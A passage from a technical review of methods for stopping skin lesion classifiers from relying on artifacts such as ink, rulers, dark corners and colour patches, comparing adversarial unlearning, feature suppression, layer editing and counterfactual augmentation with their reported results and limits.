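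The third algorithm, a hybrid, combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 75.0% with standard training, 83.6% with gradient reversal alone, 85.3% with the confusion loss alone, 89.4% with the hybrid and 90.3% with Learning Not to Learn.

Gains were smaller on photographs of faces. A network that learned to classify gender from photographs of young women and older men was correct for 59.9% of young men and older women with standard training and 68.0% with Learning Not to Learn. Kim and colleagues suggest that age and gender are not fully independent in photographs of faces, so removing one also removes some of the other, whereas colour is unrelated to the category of a digit or a pet. Skin images may have the same problem. Dark corners tend to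 appear with large lesions, so a network that unlearns dark corners could lose some information about lesion size.

### Seven heads on the trap sets

Bissoto and colleagues applied Learning Not to Learn to skin lesions in 2020, with a separate head for each of their seven annotated artifacts. They trained and tested the networks on their trap sets. The first two of the ResNet's four major blocks of layers served as the feature extractor, the other two belonged to the diagnosis head, and each artifact head was a single layer. They trained the network on the diagnosis for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), then attached the artifact heads and trained for another 100 with the reversed gradient multiplied by 0.3.

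The AUC of ResNet18 on the trap test rose from 0.447 to 0.514, which is still close to guessing and well below the 0.624 that the same type of network had reached with the average background. The deeper ResNet152 reached 0.545 with the seven heads. Bissoto and colleagues did not report a ResNet152 with standard training. The nearest comparison, Inceptionv4, scored 0.526, and the gap of 0.019 is smaller than the variation between ResNet152 runs (0.030).

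They also tried three changes, none of which improved the results:

- They trained on the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, using their artifact detectors to label the images, in case the heads needed more data.
- They attached the artifact heads to ResNet152 after the third block as well as after the second, so that unlearning could reach more complex features.
- They gave the artifact heads more layers, expecting that a better detector would send the extractor more useful gradients.

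Bissoto and colleagues took the low scores as a sign of how entangled the artifacts are with the diagnosis. They concluded that current debiasing methods were not ready for skin lesion models, at least on trap sets this difficult.

### One head on the Heidelberg lesions

Two years later, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, got much better results with one artifact at a time. They wanted to reproduce the false alarms that ink and scale bars had caused in the Heidelberg studies. They did not have access to the commercial network or its training images, so they built a similar bias into public data. They combined the 2017 and 2020 ISIC images (35,574 in total) and checked or entered the labels for ink and rulers by hand. For the ink experiment, they deleted every benign image with ink and added 20 randomly altered copies of each malignant image with ink. They made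 a separate training set for rulers in the same way, with 18 copies.

They then tested the networks on the same 130 lesions that the Heidelberg researchers had used, with and without ink. The scale-bar images were not public, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei digitally pasted rulers onto the plain photographs, which changes nothing else in the picture. The Heidelberg group had found no significant difference between pasted and real rulers, but it also found that the effect varied greatly between scale bar designs, so the results may not hold for every ruler. The table gives the AUC averaged over six runs.

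| Training | Ink experiment, plain | Ink experiment, with ink | Ruler experiment, plain | Ruler experiment, with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method closed about 60% of the performance gap between plain and inked images, and about three quarters of the gap for rulers. Performance on the plain images hardly changed. The networks received the original images with the artifacts visible, so this is evidence that unlearning reduced their reliance on ink and rulers. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei acknowledge that some reliance remained.

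The ranking of the methods is much less certain. Learning Not to Learn did best of the three on ink and worst on rulers. The results on images with artifacts varied between runs by 0.013 to 0.031, so the hybrid and Learning Not to Learn are effectively tied on ink, and Turning a Blind Eye is barely distinguishable from standard training.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the network with standard training misclassified about 41 of the 130 lesions when a ruler was in the picture, and the hybrid misclassified about 13. Each misclassified 5 on plain images. With ink, standard training made about 19 errors and the hybrid about 11. Turning a Blind Eye made about 21, slightly more than standard training, even though its AUC was slightly higher.

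In the ink experiment, unlearning worked even though the training set had no benign lesions with ink. A reweighting method like GroupDRO would have had no such images to emphasise.

### Why the two papers disagree

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that some of the seven heads Bissoto and colleagues used may have harmed the network or interfered with one another, since they were never tested one at a time. Their own paper, which also trained heads to unlearn the camera type, gives some support for this. On images from other sources, a second head usually gave no improvement over the best single one, and one pair of heads did far worse than either head alone.

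The choice of algorithm may also have been part of the problem. The 2020 study used only Learning Not to Learn, which was the weakest method for rulers in the 2022 study. Rulers have one of the strongest links with the diagnosis in the trap sets.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also positioned the heads differently, putting both at the end of the network and making each a single layer. If the diagnosis score tended to be higher on images with ink, such an artifact head could detect ink by copying the score, so the diagnosis head could hardly use an artifact that the artifact head couldn't detect. In the 2020 networks, the diagnosis head had half of the network's blocks, and could have reconstructed a ruler from features in which a single layer couldn't detect one. Giving the artifact heads more layers should have helped, but it didn't, so head position is probably not the whole explanation.

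The kind of bias also matters. The ink experiment strengthened one cue and left the others mostly unchanged. In the trap sets, several artifacts are linked to the diagnosis at once, along with any unannotated features that accompany them, such as the clinic's equipment. With seven heads, the model can unlearn only the seven labeled artifacts.

An artifact that is strongly correlated with the diagnosis is hard to unlearn, however many heads are used. Suppose a training set has 1,000 benign images without ink and 200 malignant images, half of them with ink. Features that perfectly encoded the diagnosis and nothing else would still let an artifact head detect ink with an AUC of 0.95, because every inked lesion is malignant. Forcing the artifact head to guess uniformly would therefore mean discarding much of the diagnostic information. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*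 (2022) similarly concludes that when the cue and the label are strongly correlated, it is extremely difficult to separate them without harming performance. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used small weights for their unlearning terms (0.03 for the confusion loss and 0.01 for the entropy term), which may be why their networks kept their accuracy on plain images but also kept some of their reliance on ink.

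The most important difference is probably the test. In the Heidelberg test, every lesion in the inked set has ink, so a network that raised all their scores equally would keep its AUC. On a trap set, the same network would mostly raise the scores of benign lesions, and its AUC would fall sharply. A much smaller remaining reliance on artifacts is therefore enough to lower the AUC on a trap set. The Heidelberg lesions are also easy to classify, with an AUC of at least 0.99 on plain images, so the networks could still use a strong signal from the lesion once the ink mattered less.

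The two results are compatible. A single head can make a network much less sensitive to one known artifact, but seven heads did not make a network reliable when most of the cues around the lesion pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Neither paper includes the other's test. Training a single ruler head on a trap set, and seven heads on the skewed ISIC images, would show how much of the gap comes from the heads and how much from the data.

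### Does unlearning one artifact strengthen another?

A network that stops using ink may rely more on rulers. The best evidence for this comes from outside dermatology. In the UrbanCars experiment by Li and colleagues, a reweighting method that had labels only for the background more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the other cue. They also found a less clear-cut case in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

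One of the networks they tested had been trained on images with altered textures, to reduce its reliance on texture. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard network, so the evidence for greater reliance is mixed.

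Li and colleagues did not test adversarial unlearning, and there is reason to expect it to behave differently from the methods they compared, because the artifact head can use any feature that helps predict the artifact. In the two-clinic example, where one clinic often used rulers and the other often had dark corners, a head could predict whether a ruler is present with an AUC of 0.71 from dark corners alone and 0.85 from the clinic. Unlearning rulers would therefore also push the extractor away from dark corners and signs of the clinic, whereas erasing rulers from the images leaves those cues untouched. Unlearning would also push the extractor away from useful features that correlate with rulers, such as lesion size.

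We don't know whether this protects against a shift in practice. Alavi notes that any set of image edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and the same is true of artifact heads. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had images of the same lesions with ink and with rulers, so they could have tested this directly by scoring the ink-unlearned network on the ruler images before and after unlearning. However, they report only how each network responded to the artifact it had unlearned.

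### What a failing artifact head proves

Kim and colleagues write that their artifact head ends up unable to predict the cue because the extractor has unlearned it, not because the head is poorly trained. The head's failure is weak evidence for this, because the extractor can store the same information in a form that this particular classifier, which is often a single layer, doesn't detect. A better check is to freeze the features after training and train a new classifier, or probe, to predict the artifact from them.

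Alvi and colleagues came fairly close to such a check, because their procedure retrains the artifact heads before each change to the features. They trained face classifiers and reported how accurately the heads could still predict attributes that unlearning was meant to remove. Accuracy was within about five percentage points of chance in 9 of 12 cases. In the worst case, a network for head pose, an artifact head still predicted ancestral origin with 39% accuracy, compared with 88% before unlearning and 25% by chance. These appear to be the same heads used in the unlearning, so a new and larger classifier might have recovered more information.

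Neither of the skin studies reports a new probe. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei show a few heatmaps in which the network seems to focus on the lesion again after unlearning ink, but they describe their heatmap method as simple, with known problems.

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, trained new probes, mostly on everyday photographs. Their three main datasets link birds to backgrounds, hair colour to gender, and dog size to indoor or outdoor scenes. For each dataset, they examined seven treated networks. Three used existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, including GroupDRO, and four used unlearning methods adapted to make the cue unreadable within each class. They did not test Learning Not to Learn or Turning a Blind Eye, though the adapted methods have a similar aim.

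The probes detected the cue almost as accurately after treatment as after standard training. For birds, a linear probe that predicted the background within each class was 85.0% accurate after standard training and 84.6% accurate on average after treatment. The figures were 77.6% and 77.4% for hair colour, and 95.1% and 95.2% for dogs. One of the seven methods retrains only the last layer and so leaves the features unchanged, but even allowing for that, there is little sign that the treatments removed the cue from the features.

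A readable cue may still go unused, as Rane and colleagues showed with the pasted lens outline. Lu and Ji therefore tested whether the original diagnosis head (or its equivalent for birds and dogs) would respond to the cue if the cue became stronger:

1. Within each class, they find the direction in the features that separates images with the cue from images without it.
2. They measure how far each test image lies from its class average along that direction, and triple the distance.
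3. They pass the altered features to the original head and record how much accuracy falls in the worst-performing group.

The fall was only 2 to 3 points for networks trained from the start on balanced groups, but 13 to 48 points for the four adapted unlearning methods, depending on the method and dataset. Tripling the distance along random directions, or along directions found with shuffled labels, caused a fall of at most 1.2 points on average, so the damage came from the cue, not the disturbance. The unlearning methods had mostly weakened the cue's effect on the output while leaving the head able to respond to it.

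Lu and Ji also ran the test on ISIC 2019 images. They added date stamps more often to melanomas in the training set, then scored each test image with and without a stamp. Amplifying the stamp lowered worst-group accuracy by 31.8 points for the method that retrains the last layer and by 17.9 points for one of the adapted unlearning methods. With GroupDRO, it mainly increased the number of stamped images of other lesions diagnosed as melanoma. The network trained on balanced groups was largely stable.

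For a clinic, this failure is less serious than a bad result on a paired test, because no camera would triple a direction in a network's features, and Lu and Ji call the setting a stress test. But it is a reason for caution if someone later retrains an unlearned network on new images, or if artifacts in a clinic are much more prominent than those in the test. Their test also detects only one kind of direction in the last layer of features, so a network that passes could still encode the cue in another form.

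Recent work on skin images has mostly used other methods. For example, *CAMEO* uses lesion masks, and *SWiFT* (2025) reduces bias by fine-tuning a network's weights through a soft mask. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained artifact heads on skin lesions and then checked both the paired scores and a new probe.

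## Pasting colour patches into images to test corrected models

The coloured patches, which in the ISIC images of Nauta and colleagues lie only beside benign lesions, allow a direct test of the most dangerous kind of error, a missed cancer. An ordinary test can't reveal the danger, because the malignant test images don't have patches either. Nauta and colleagues therefore made the missing images themselves:

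1. They cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into the 492 malignant test images.
2. They discarded the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361.
3. They ran their paired test on each lesion, setting the threshold for a malignant diagnosis at a probability of 0.4 to catch more cancers.

The network correctly identified 88.6% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 19.1% with one. The predicted probability of malignancy fell for 98.9% of the images, and the average change was 0.462. When the researchers filled the same areas with artificial skin instead of a patch, the scores barely changed, so the patch itself caused the fall, not the loss of what it covered.

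They report that 69.5% of the diagnoses flipped. They describe this as a share of the lesions that the network first classified correctly, but the two sensitivities show that it is a share of all 361 lesions. Of the roughly 320 correctly classified lesions, about 251 flipped, or 78%. The 78% is comparable with results from studies that count only lesions classified correctly at first.

### Erasing the patches and retraining

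Nauta and colleagues also trained a second network on images with the patches erased, despite the risk that it would learn to recognise the repairs. They first trained an inpainting program to fill ellipses near the edges of patch-free images, so that it would only produce skin, and then used it to erase the patches from the training images. They froze the pretrained earlier layers of both networks, so only the final layers learned from skin images.

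The table gives the share of lesions that each network classified correctly.

| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign, with their own patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same benign images, patch erased | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Retraining reduced the share of correctly classified malignant lesions that the network switched to benign when a patch was added, from 78% to about 39%. But the retrained network is still unsafe, because it misses nearly half of all cancers photographed beside a patch.

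This result is surprising because the retrained network never saw an intact patch beside a benign lesion in training. Nauta and colleagues suspect that its predictions are unreliable because patches are now unfamiliar. That would explain scores moving in both directions, but 93.4% of them fell. A useful control would be to paste in an object unrelated to diagnosis in the training images, such as a plain grey square. If that also lowered the scores, the problem would be a general weakness with unfamiliar objects rather than a remnant of the patch shortcut.

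Retraining lowered sensitivity by 4.7 points on malignant lesions without a patch and raised specificity by 4.9 points on benign lesions that never had a patch. Both changes could come from the scores shifting down slightly relative to the fixed threshold, so they aren't evidence that the network became better or worse at judging lesions.

### Removing the images with patches

A simpler remedy is to leave the images with patches out of the training set. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, did this with a program that finds the images by describing them in words. They trained a vision-language model, which writes text about pictures, on unlabelled nature photographs and then applied it to 29,967 ISIC images. It produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" although nobody had told it about patches. The classifier is a simple one that estimates the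 diagnosis from how well each phrase in a fixed list matches an image. The filtering has three steps:

1. The researchers group similar phrases and keep the ten groups that best identify SONIC images. SONIC is an ISIC collection of benign lesions photographed with patches.
2. They give each training image the highest of its ten matching scores and flag the images above a threshold.
3. They remove the 6,463 flagged images and retrain the classifier on the rest, with the same list of phrases.

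They then pasted colour patches into malignant test images and counted errors only among lesions that each classifier had classified correctly without them. The error rate fell from 74.9% to 59.9% after correction, so the corrected classifier still labelled about six in ten of these cancers benign.

The filter's misses are one likely reason. It found 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it flagged had one. If these rates hold for the training set, about 1,200 images with patches remained in it. All of them would be benign, so patches would be rarer but still appear only in benign images. Unfamiliar objects may also disturb the phrase scores, as they may have disturbed Nauta's retrained network.

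Xiang and colleagues needed the SONIC labels to choose the phrase groups, so their method can reveal an unlabelled artifact but can't remove it without labels. With the same labels, they could have removed every SONIC image directly. Retraining the classifier without those images and repeating the patch test would show how much of the remaining 59.9% comes from images that the filter missed. They also don't report how filtering affected the classifier's accuracy on images without patches.

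### Penalising the patch region

Researchers can also keep every image and penalise the network for using the patch. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, did this on 21,654 ISIC images, 2,282 of them malignant. Their method works as follows:

1. A program divides each image into areas of similar colour and marks those that differ substantially from typical light skin as patches.
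2. A technique called contextual decomposition splits the network's score for each diagnosis into a part β that comes from the patch and a part γ that comes from everything else. It carries both parts through the network layer by layer, so that at the end β + γ equals the ordinary score.
3. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on β.

For an unwanted patch, the total is

diagnosis loss + λ × [sum over images of |β(patch)|]

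where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an image's benign score is 3.0, of which 2.0 comes from the patch. The penalty for that score is then 2λ, and the network can avoid it only by getting the benign score from the rest of the picture. In the general form, the researcher chooses a target value for β and the penalty measures the distance from it. The target for patches is zero.

An older method, Right for the Right Reasons, instead penalises how sensitive the output is to small changes in the unwanted pixels. That requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory, whereas contextual decomposition needs only ordinary gradients.

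The table shows results averaged over three runs. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of malignant diagnoses that are correct. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

| Training | AUC, no patches in test | F1, no patches in test | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Standard, images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
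| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The penalty raised the AUC on patch-free images by 0.02 over standard training and by 0.01 over training without the images that had patches. These gains are small but larger than the variation between runs (below 0.006). The comparison with Right for the Right Reasons is less fair. Because of memory limits, Rieger and colleagues had to train that version on small batches with a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

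None of these figures measures how much the networks depend on patches. Patches appear only beside benign lesions in the test set, so relying on them helps a network on these images. But the network trained without any patch images reached an AUC of 0.93 on all test images, the same as the one trained with them. The lesions with patches must therefore be easy to recognise as benign without the patches, and the AUC hardly changes whether or not a network uses them. Pasting patches into malignant images would have settled the question, but Rieger and colleagues did not do this.

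Two of their other experiments suggest that such penalties work better when the misleading cue is separate from the object being classified. In one, a grey patch in a corner of the picture indicated which handwritten digit was shown. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 97.2% with their penalty and to 99.0% with Right for the Right Reasons. In the other, the digit's colour was the cue, and the test images had inverted colours. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to only 31.0% with their penalty, and Right for the Right Reasons made no difference. A sticker beside a lesion resembles the corner patch, while ink or hair across the lesion is closer to the coloured digits.

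The penalty also depends on finding the patch first. Nauta and colleagues had to enlarge the masks published with this study. If a mask leaves the rim of a patch uncovered, the penalty doesn't apply there, so the network can keep using the rim. The rule for finding patches compares each area with light skin, so it may work badly on patients with darker skin.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) raise a more general objection in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Earlier research had shown that people can alter a network to produce almost any explanation without changing its predictions, so Anders and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation penalty to the training loss isn't guaranteed to correct how the network uses its input. Rieger and colleagues write that their approach assumes a truthful explanation method.

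### Suppressing the patch inside the network

Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation, which changes the features instead of the explanation. Like the methods that Zaigrajew and colleagues compared, it finds the direction in a layer's features that corresponds to an artifact and suppresses that direction. The direction comes from the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with the artifact from images without it.

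Let a be the layer's output for an image and v the artifact direction, scaled to length 1. The product v·a then measures how strongly the image shows the artifact. Suppressing the direction amounts to replacing a with

a′ = a − (v·a − c) × v

This sets the measurement to a constant c for every image and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The method comes in two versions:

- **P-ClArC**, the projective version, adds this step to a finished network, with c at a value typical of images without the artifact. It needs little or no retraining. The later layers no longer receive the cue, but the earlier ones still detect it, so the cue is hidden and not removed.
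- **A-ClArC**, the augmentative version, adds the artifact's signal to the features of training images from every class and continues training. The artifact then no longer predicts the diagnosis, and the network has a reason to use other features. Pasting artifacts into the training images themselves follows the same logic.

Suppression can harm real lesion features if the direction v is slightly wrong. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, the first for the patch and the second for the lesion's regularity, and the benign score is their sum. Without a patch, a regular benign lesion gives (0, 1) and an irregular malignant one gives (0, −1), so their scores differ by 2. A patch adds 1 to the first number. Because patches occur only beside benign lesions, which tend to be regular, the linear classifier might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Suppressing that direction cuts the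 effect of a patch from +1 to −0.12, so the correction appears to work, but it also shrinks the difference between the two lesions' scores from 2 to 0.32.

This can happen in practice, at least with everyday photographs. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) added a logo to about half of the training images in one class and then tried several corrections. The table shows accuracy on images of that class without the logo. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

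| Correction | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 81.3% |
| P-ClArC | 16.9% | 8.3% |
| A-ClArC | 76.8% | 75.7% |

P-ClArC nearly eliminated the benefit of the logo, but it also removed most of the network's ability to recognise the class. Accuracy over all classes fell much less, from 94.0% to 88.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet. With only two classes, benign and malignant, similar damage would lower overall accuracy much more.

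Yang and colleagues gave both methods only 20 cleaned images. A direction estimated from so few is probably poor, so the methods could do less harm with more images. The comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues on skin images also suggests that the estimate matters a lot. For patches, one could estimate the direction by comparing only benign images with and without them, which would keep the diagnosis out of it but not other differences between SONIC and the rest of the archive.

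### Editing one layer with ten cleaned images

Yang and colleagues' own method changes a layer's weights directly and needs very few cleaned images. For ISIC, they took ten benign images and covered the patches by hand with skin copied from elsewhere in the picture. The program then compares the two copies of each image:

1. For every layer, it estimates how much of the difference between the two copies' scores passes through that layer in a way that an edit could change. This estimate, called an attribution, accumulates the network's gradients on the way from the patched copy to the cleaned one.
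2. It picks the layer with the highest estimate and edits that layer's weights so that the patched copy produces nearly the same output there as the cleaned copy.
3. It checks the accuracy and repeats, possibly on a different layer, until the two copies score about the same or overall accuracy has dropped by more than a fixed budget, set at 5 points for ISIC.

If W is the layer's weight matrix and k the features that the patched image feeds into it, the edited weights are

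W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The program finds the vector Λ that brings W′k closest to the output for the cleaned image. The matrix C summarises the features that the layer receives from other images, and its inverse confines the edit to k as far as possible. The edit would change only the response to patches if the patch's features were at right angles to all others, but if they overlap with the features of benign lesions, it also changes the response to those lesions.

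Yang and colleagues compared a network's accuracy on images with and without patches. All of these images are apparently benign, since only benign images have patches.

| Correction | Cleaned images used | Overall accuracy | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
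| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
| Edit to the final layer only | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Edit to the chosen layers | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning here means retraining only the last convolutional layer. With 20 cleaned images, it lowered accuracy on patch-free images by 8.5 points, and A-ClArC lowered it by 7. Editing the chosen layers lowered it by 0.5 points and nearly closed the gap. Every figure is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests test sets of 200 images. If so, each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between a gap of 1.5 and one of 5.0 is too small to rank the methods, but the advantage over the uncorrected network is clear.

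Closing the gap between the two sets is the right goal if they contain the same lesions with and without patches, but it may overcorrect if they contain different lesions, as the description of the sets suggests. Nauta's original network correctly classified 78.8% of benign lesions whose patches had been erased, but only 53.7% of those that never had one. A network that no longer used patches might therefore still do better on the first group. Yang's edited network called 37.5% of the benign lesions with patches malignant, up from 12.5% before editing, and some of these new false alarms may come from lost lesion features.

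Yang and colleagues don't report what happens when a patch lies beside a malignant lesion. Equal accuracy on benign images is indirect evidence that the network would no longer miss such cancers, but that evidence can be misleading. Nauta's retrained network was almost equally accurate on benign images with a patch and with the patch erased (99.9% and 99.3%), yet pasting in a patch still made it misclassify about 39% of the cancers it had recognised.

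### What heatmaps add

Several of these studies also use heatmaps, or saliency maps, as evidence. In the maps that Rieger and colleagues show for benign test images with patches, the corrected network gives the patch less importance than the standard network does. The difference seemed larger when the patch's colour was far from that of light skin. For images without patches, including images of cancers, the two networks' maps looked very similar. But the test set has no cancers with patches, so these maps can't show what the corrected network would do with one.

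Unlike a paired test, a heatmap doesn't measure how much the diagnosis would change without the highlighted area. The size of that area isn't a reliable guide, because a small patch can determine the diagnosis of an ambiguous lesion and a large one can have no effect if the lesion is obvious. Even when heatmaps are accurate, someone has to check them one by one, and papers usually show only a selection.

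A few GroupDRO heatmaps from the trap test shifted from the lesion to an artifact. Bissoto and colleagues give no counts, and they chose their examples from melanomas that one of the networks had misclassified while focusing on an artifact. The examples show that a corrected network's heatmap can shift this way on individual images, but not how often it does or whether the artifact caused the wrong diagnosis.

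Heatmaps are more useful for finding artifacts that nobody thought to test. Rieger and colleagues noticed in their maps that rulers were important to both the standard and the corrected network. Anders and colleagues automate such searches by grouping the heatmaps of thousands of images by similarity, so a person only has to inspect a few unusual groups. They then check each suspected artifact by measuring how sensitive the network is to the direction that represents it in the network's activations.

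### Reliance on other cues

In a rough count by Rieger and colleagues, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained a ruler or similar scale. The penalty on patches did not stop the network from relying on rulers, as one would expect, since nothing in the training loss discouraged it. The maps don't show whether the network relied on rulers more after the penalty than before. Nauta and colleagues also saw signs of reliance on rulers, as erasing ruler marks lowered the predicted probability of malignancy in a few images.

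Neither group reports how strongly a network responded to a second artifact before and after it was corrected for patches, and neither do Xiang and colleagues or Yang and colleagues. This would be easy to test by pasting rulers into benign images, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did with the Heidelberg lesions, and comparing how much the malignancy score rises in the original and corrected networks.

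Nauta's own figures suggest another shift. After retraining, the network correctly classified 99.3% of the benign images whose patches had been erased, but only 58.6% of the benign images that never had patches. The original network classified 78.8% and 53.7% correctly, so retraining improved accuracy by 20.5 points on the first group and only 4.9 on the second. With the patches gone, the network must have learned to recognise the first group from something else in those images.

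That could be an effect of the repair. To check for this, Nauta and colleagues had erased random ellipses of skin from images without patches. Sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0% in the original network and from 86.8% to 79.3% in the retrained one, while specificity rose by 2.2 and 4.6 points. They saw little evidence that the retrained network linked repairs with benign lesions, but such a link would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and both changed about twice as much as in the original network. Still, a 4.6-point gain in specificity is far too small to explain a gap of 40 points.

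The rest of the gap probably comes from the lesions or from how they were photographed. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign. If so, the network may have learned something useful. But the images with patches belong to a separate collection, and a network could recognise that collection by its lighting, cameras or patients as reliably as by the patches, just as dark corners identified a clinic in the two-clinic example. A network that had learned those signs would pass every test that only adds or removes a patch. Telling these explanations apart would require malignant lesions photographed under the same conditions, and SONIC contains only benign ones.

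## Counterfactual training images with artifacts added or erased

Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into cancer images only to test their networks. Researchers can also train on such counterfactual images, which are copies that change only the artifact or the background and keep the original diagnosis as the label. A network trained on many cancers with patches is less likely to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Because the training set includes the artifact on both benign and malignant lesions, a clinic can use its own photographs without cleaning them first. But the artifact stops predicting the diagnosis only if it becomes equally common in both classes, which random insertion doesn't achieve.

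### What random insertion does to a link

Suppose rulers appear in 40% of the melanoma images and 10% of the benign images in a training set. The odds of a ruler are 40 to 60 for melanomas and 10 to 90 for benign lesions, which gives an odds ratio of 6. The ratio would be 1 if rulers were unrelated to the diagnosis.

A program now pastes a ruler into a random half of the images that lack one. That adds 30 rulers per 100 melanomas and 45 per 100 benign images, so the shares rise to 70% and 55%. The odds ratio falls to 1.9, which is much weaker than 6 but still a usable cue. In general, if the program inserts a ruler with probability p whatever the diagnosis, the odds ratio becomes

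(0.67 + p) / (0.11 + p)

where 0.67 and 0.11 are the original odds for melanomas and benign lesions. It is still about 1.5 when p is close to 1. If every image has a ruler, the cue is useless, but then the network never sees a lesion without one.

To break the link between rulers and melanoma, the program has to insert rulers at a different rate in each class. For a share t of the images in each class to have rulers, it has to add them to (t − 0.4)/0.6 of the melanomas without a ruler and (t − 0.1)/0.9 of the benign images without one.

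| Insertion rate, melanomas | Insertion rate, benign | Melanomas with ruler | Benign with ruler | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 55% | 1.9 |
| 0 | 33% | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 67% | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |

This assumes that the network can't distinguish pasted rulers from real ones. In the last row, the 100 melanomas have 40 real and 30 pasted rulers, and the 100 benign images have 10 real and 60 pasted ones. A network that can distinguish them can still use real rulers as a sign of melanoma and pasted ones as a sign of a benign lesion.

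Another option is to add an edited copy of every image, with a ruler pasted in if the original had none and erased if it had one. Exactly half of the images in each class then have a ruler, and nobody has to calculate rates. But erasing rulers leaves repairs on 40 of every 100 edited melanoma images and only 10 of every 100 edited benign ones, so a visible repair would be a new sign of melanoma.

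### Pasting frames and rulers

In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) inserted frames (dark corners and other black borders) and rulers into benign and malignant ISIC images at the same rate. In about 4,000 hand-labelled images, frames appeared in 26% of the malignant lesions and 5% of the benign ones, and rulers in 29% and 21%. The odds ratio for frames is therefore 6.4, close to that in the invented example, and inserting frames into half the images in each class would lower it to about 1.5.

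During training, the researchers added one of six frames, randomly scaled and rotated, or a ruler copied from another photograph using one of 411 masks. They trained three types of network with insertion probabilities of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, separately for frames and rulers.

The 2023 experiment measured reliance with a paired test introduced in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020). The test inserts the artifact into every test image and counts how many diagnoses switch. In the 2020 experiment, black frames switched 22% of predictions from benign to malignant. The 2023 experiment used five frames that had not appeared in training. The table compares networks trained without inserted artifacts and networks trained with artifacts inserted into half the images.

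| Network and artifact | Insertion in training | Diagnoses switched | F1, original test images | F1, artifact inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frames | None | 25.6% | 88.2% | 51.9% |
| | 50% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-B2, frames | None | 6.7% | 86.6% | 73.8% |
| | 50% | 4.1% | 79.1% | 73.2% |
| Vision Transformer, frames | None | 66.6% | 88.9% | 32.2% |
| | 50% | 2.1% | 90.2% | 86.9% |
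| DenseNet121, rulers | None | 1.9% | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| | 50% | 1.2% | 88.9% | 88.6% |
| EfficientNet-B2, rulers | None | 2.3% | 87.9% | 76.7% |
| | 50% | 2.1% | 89.0% | 81.6% |
| Vision Transformer, rulers | None | 2.5% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| | 50% | 0.5% | 80.3% | 80.2% |

The method worked very well for frames on two of the three networks. Without the method, adding a frame changed two thirds of the Vision Transformer's diagnoses, all from benign to malignant. With it, a frame changed 2%, and the network did at least as well on ordinary images. The remaining odds ratio of about 1.5 was apparently weak enough for these two networks to rely mostly on the lesion.

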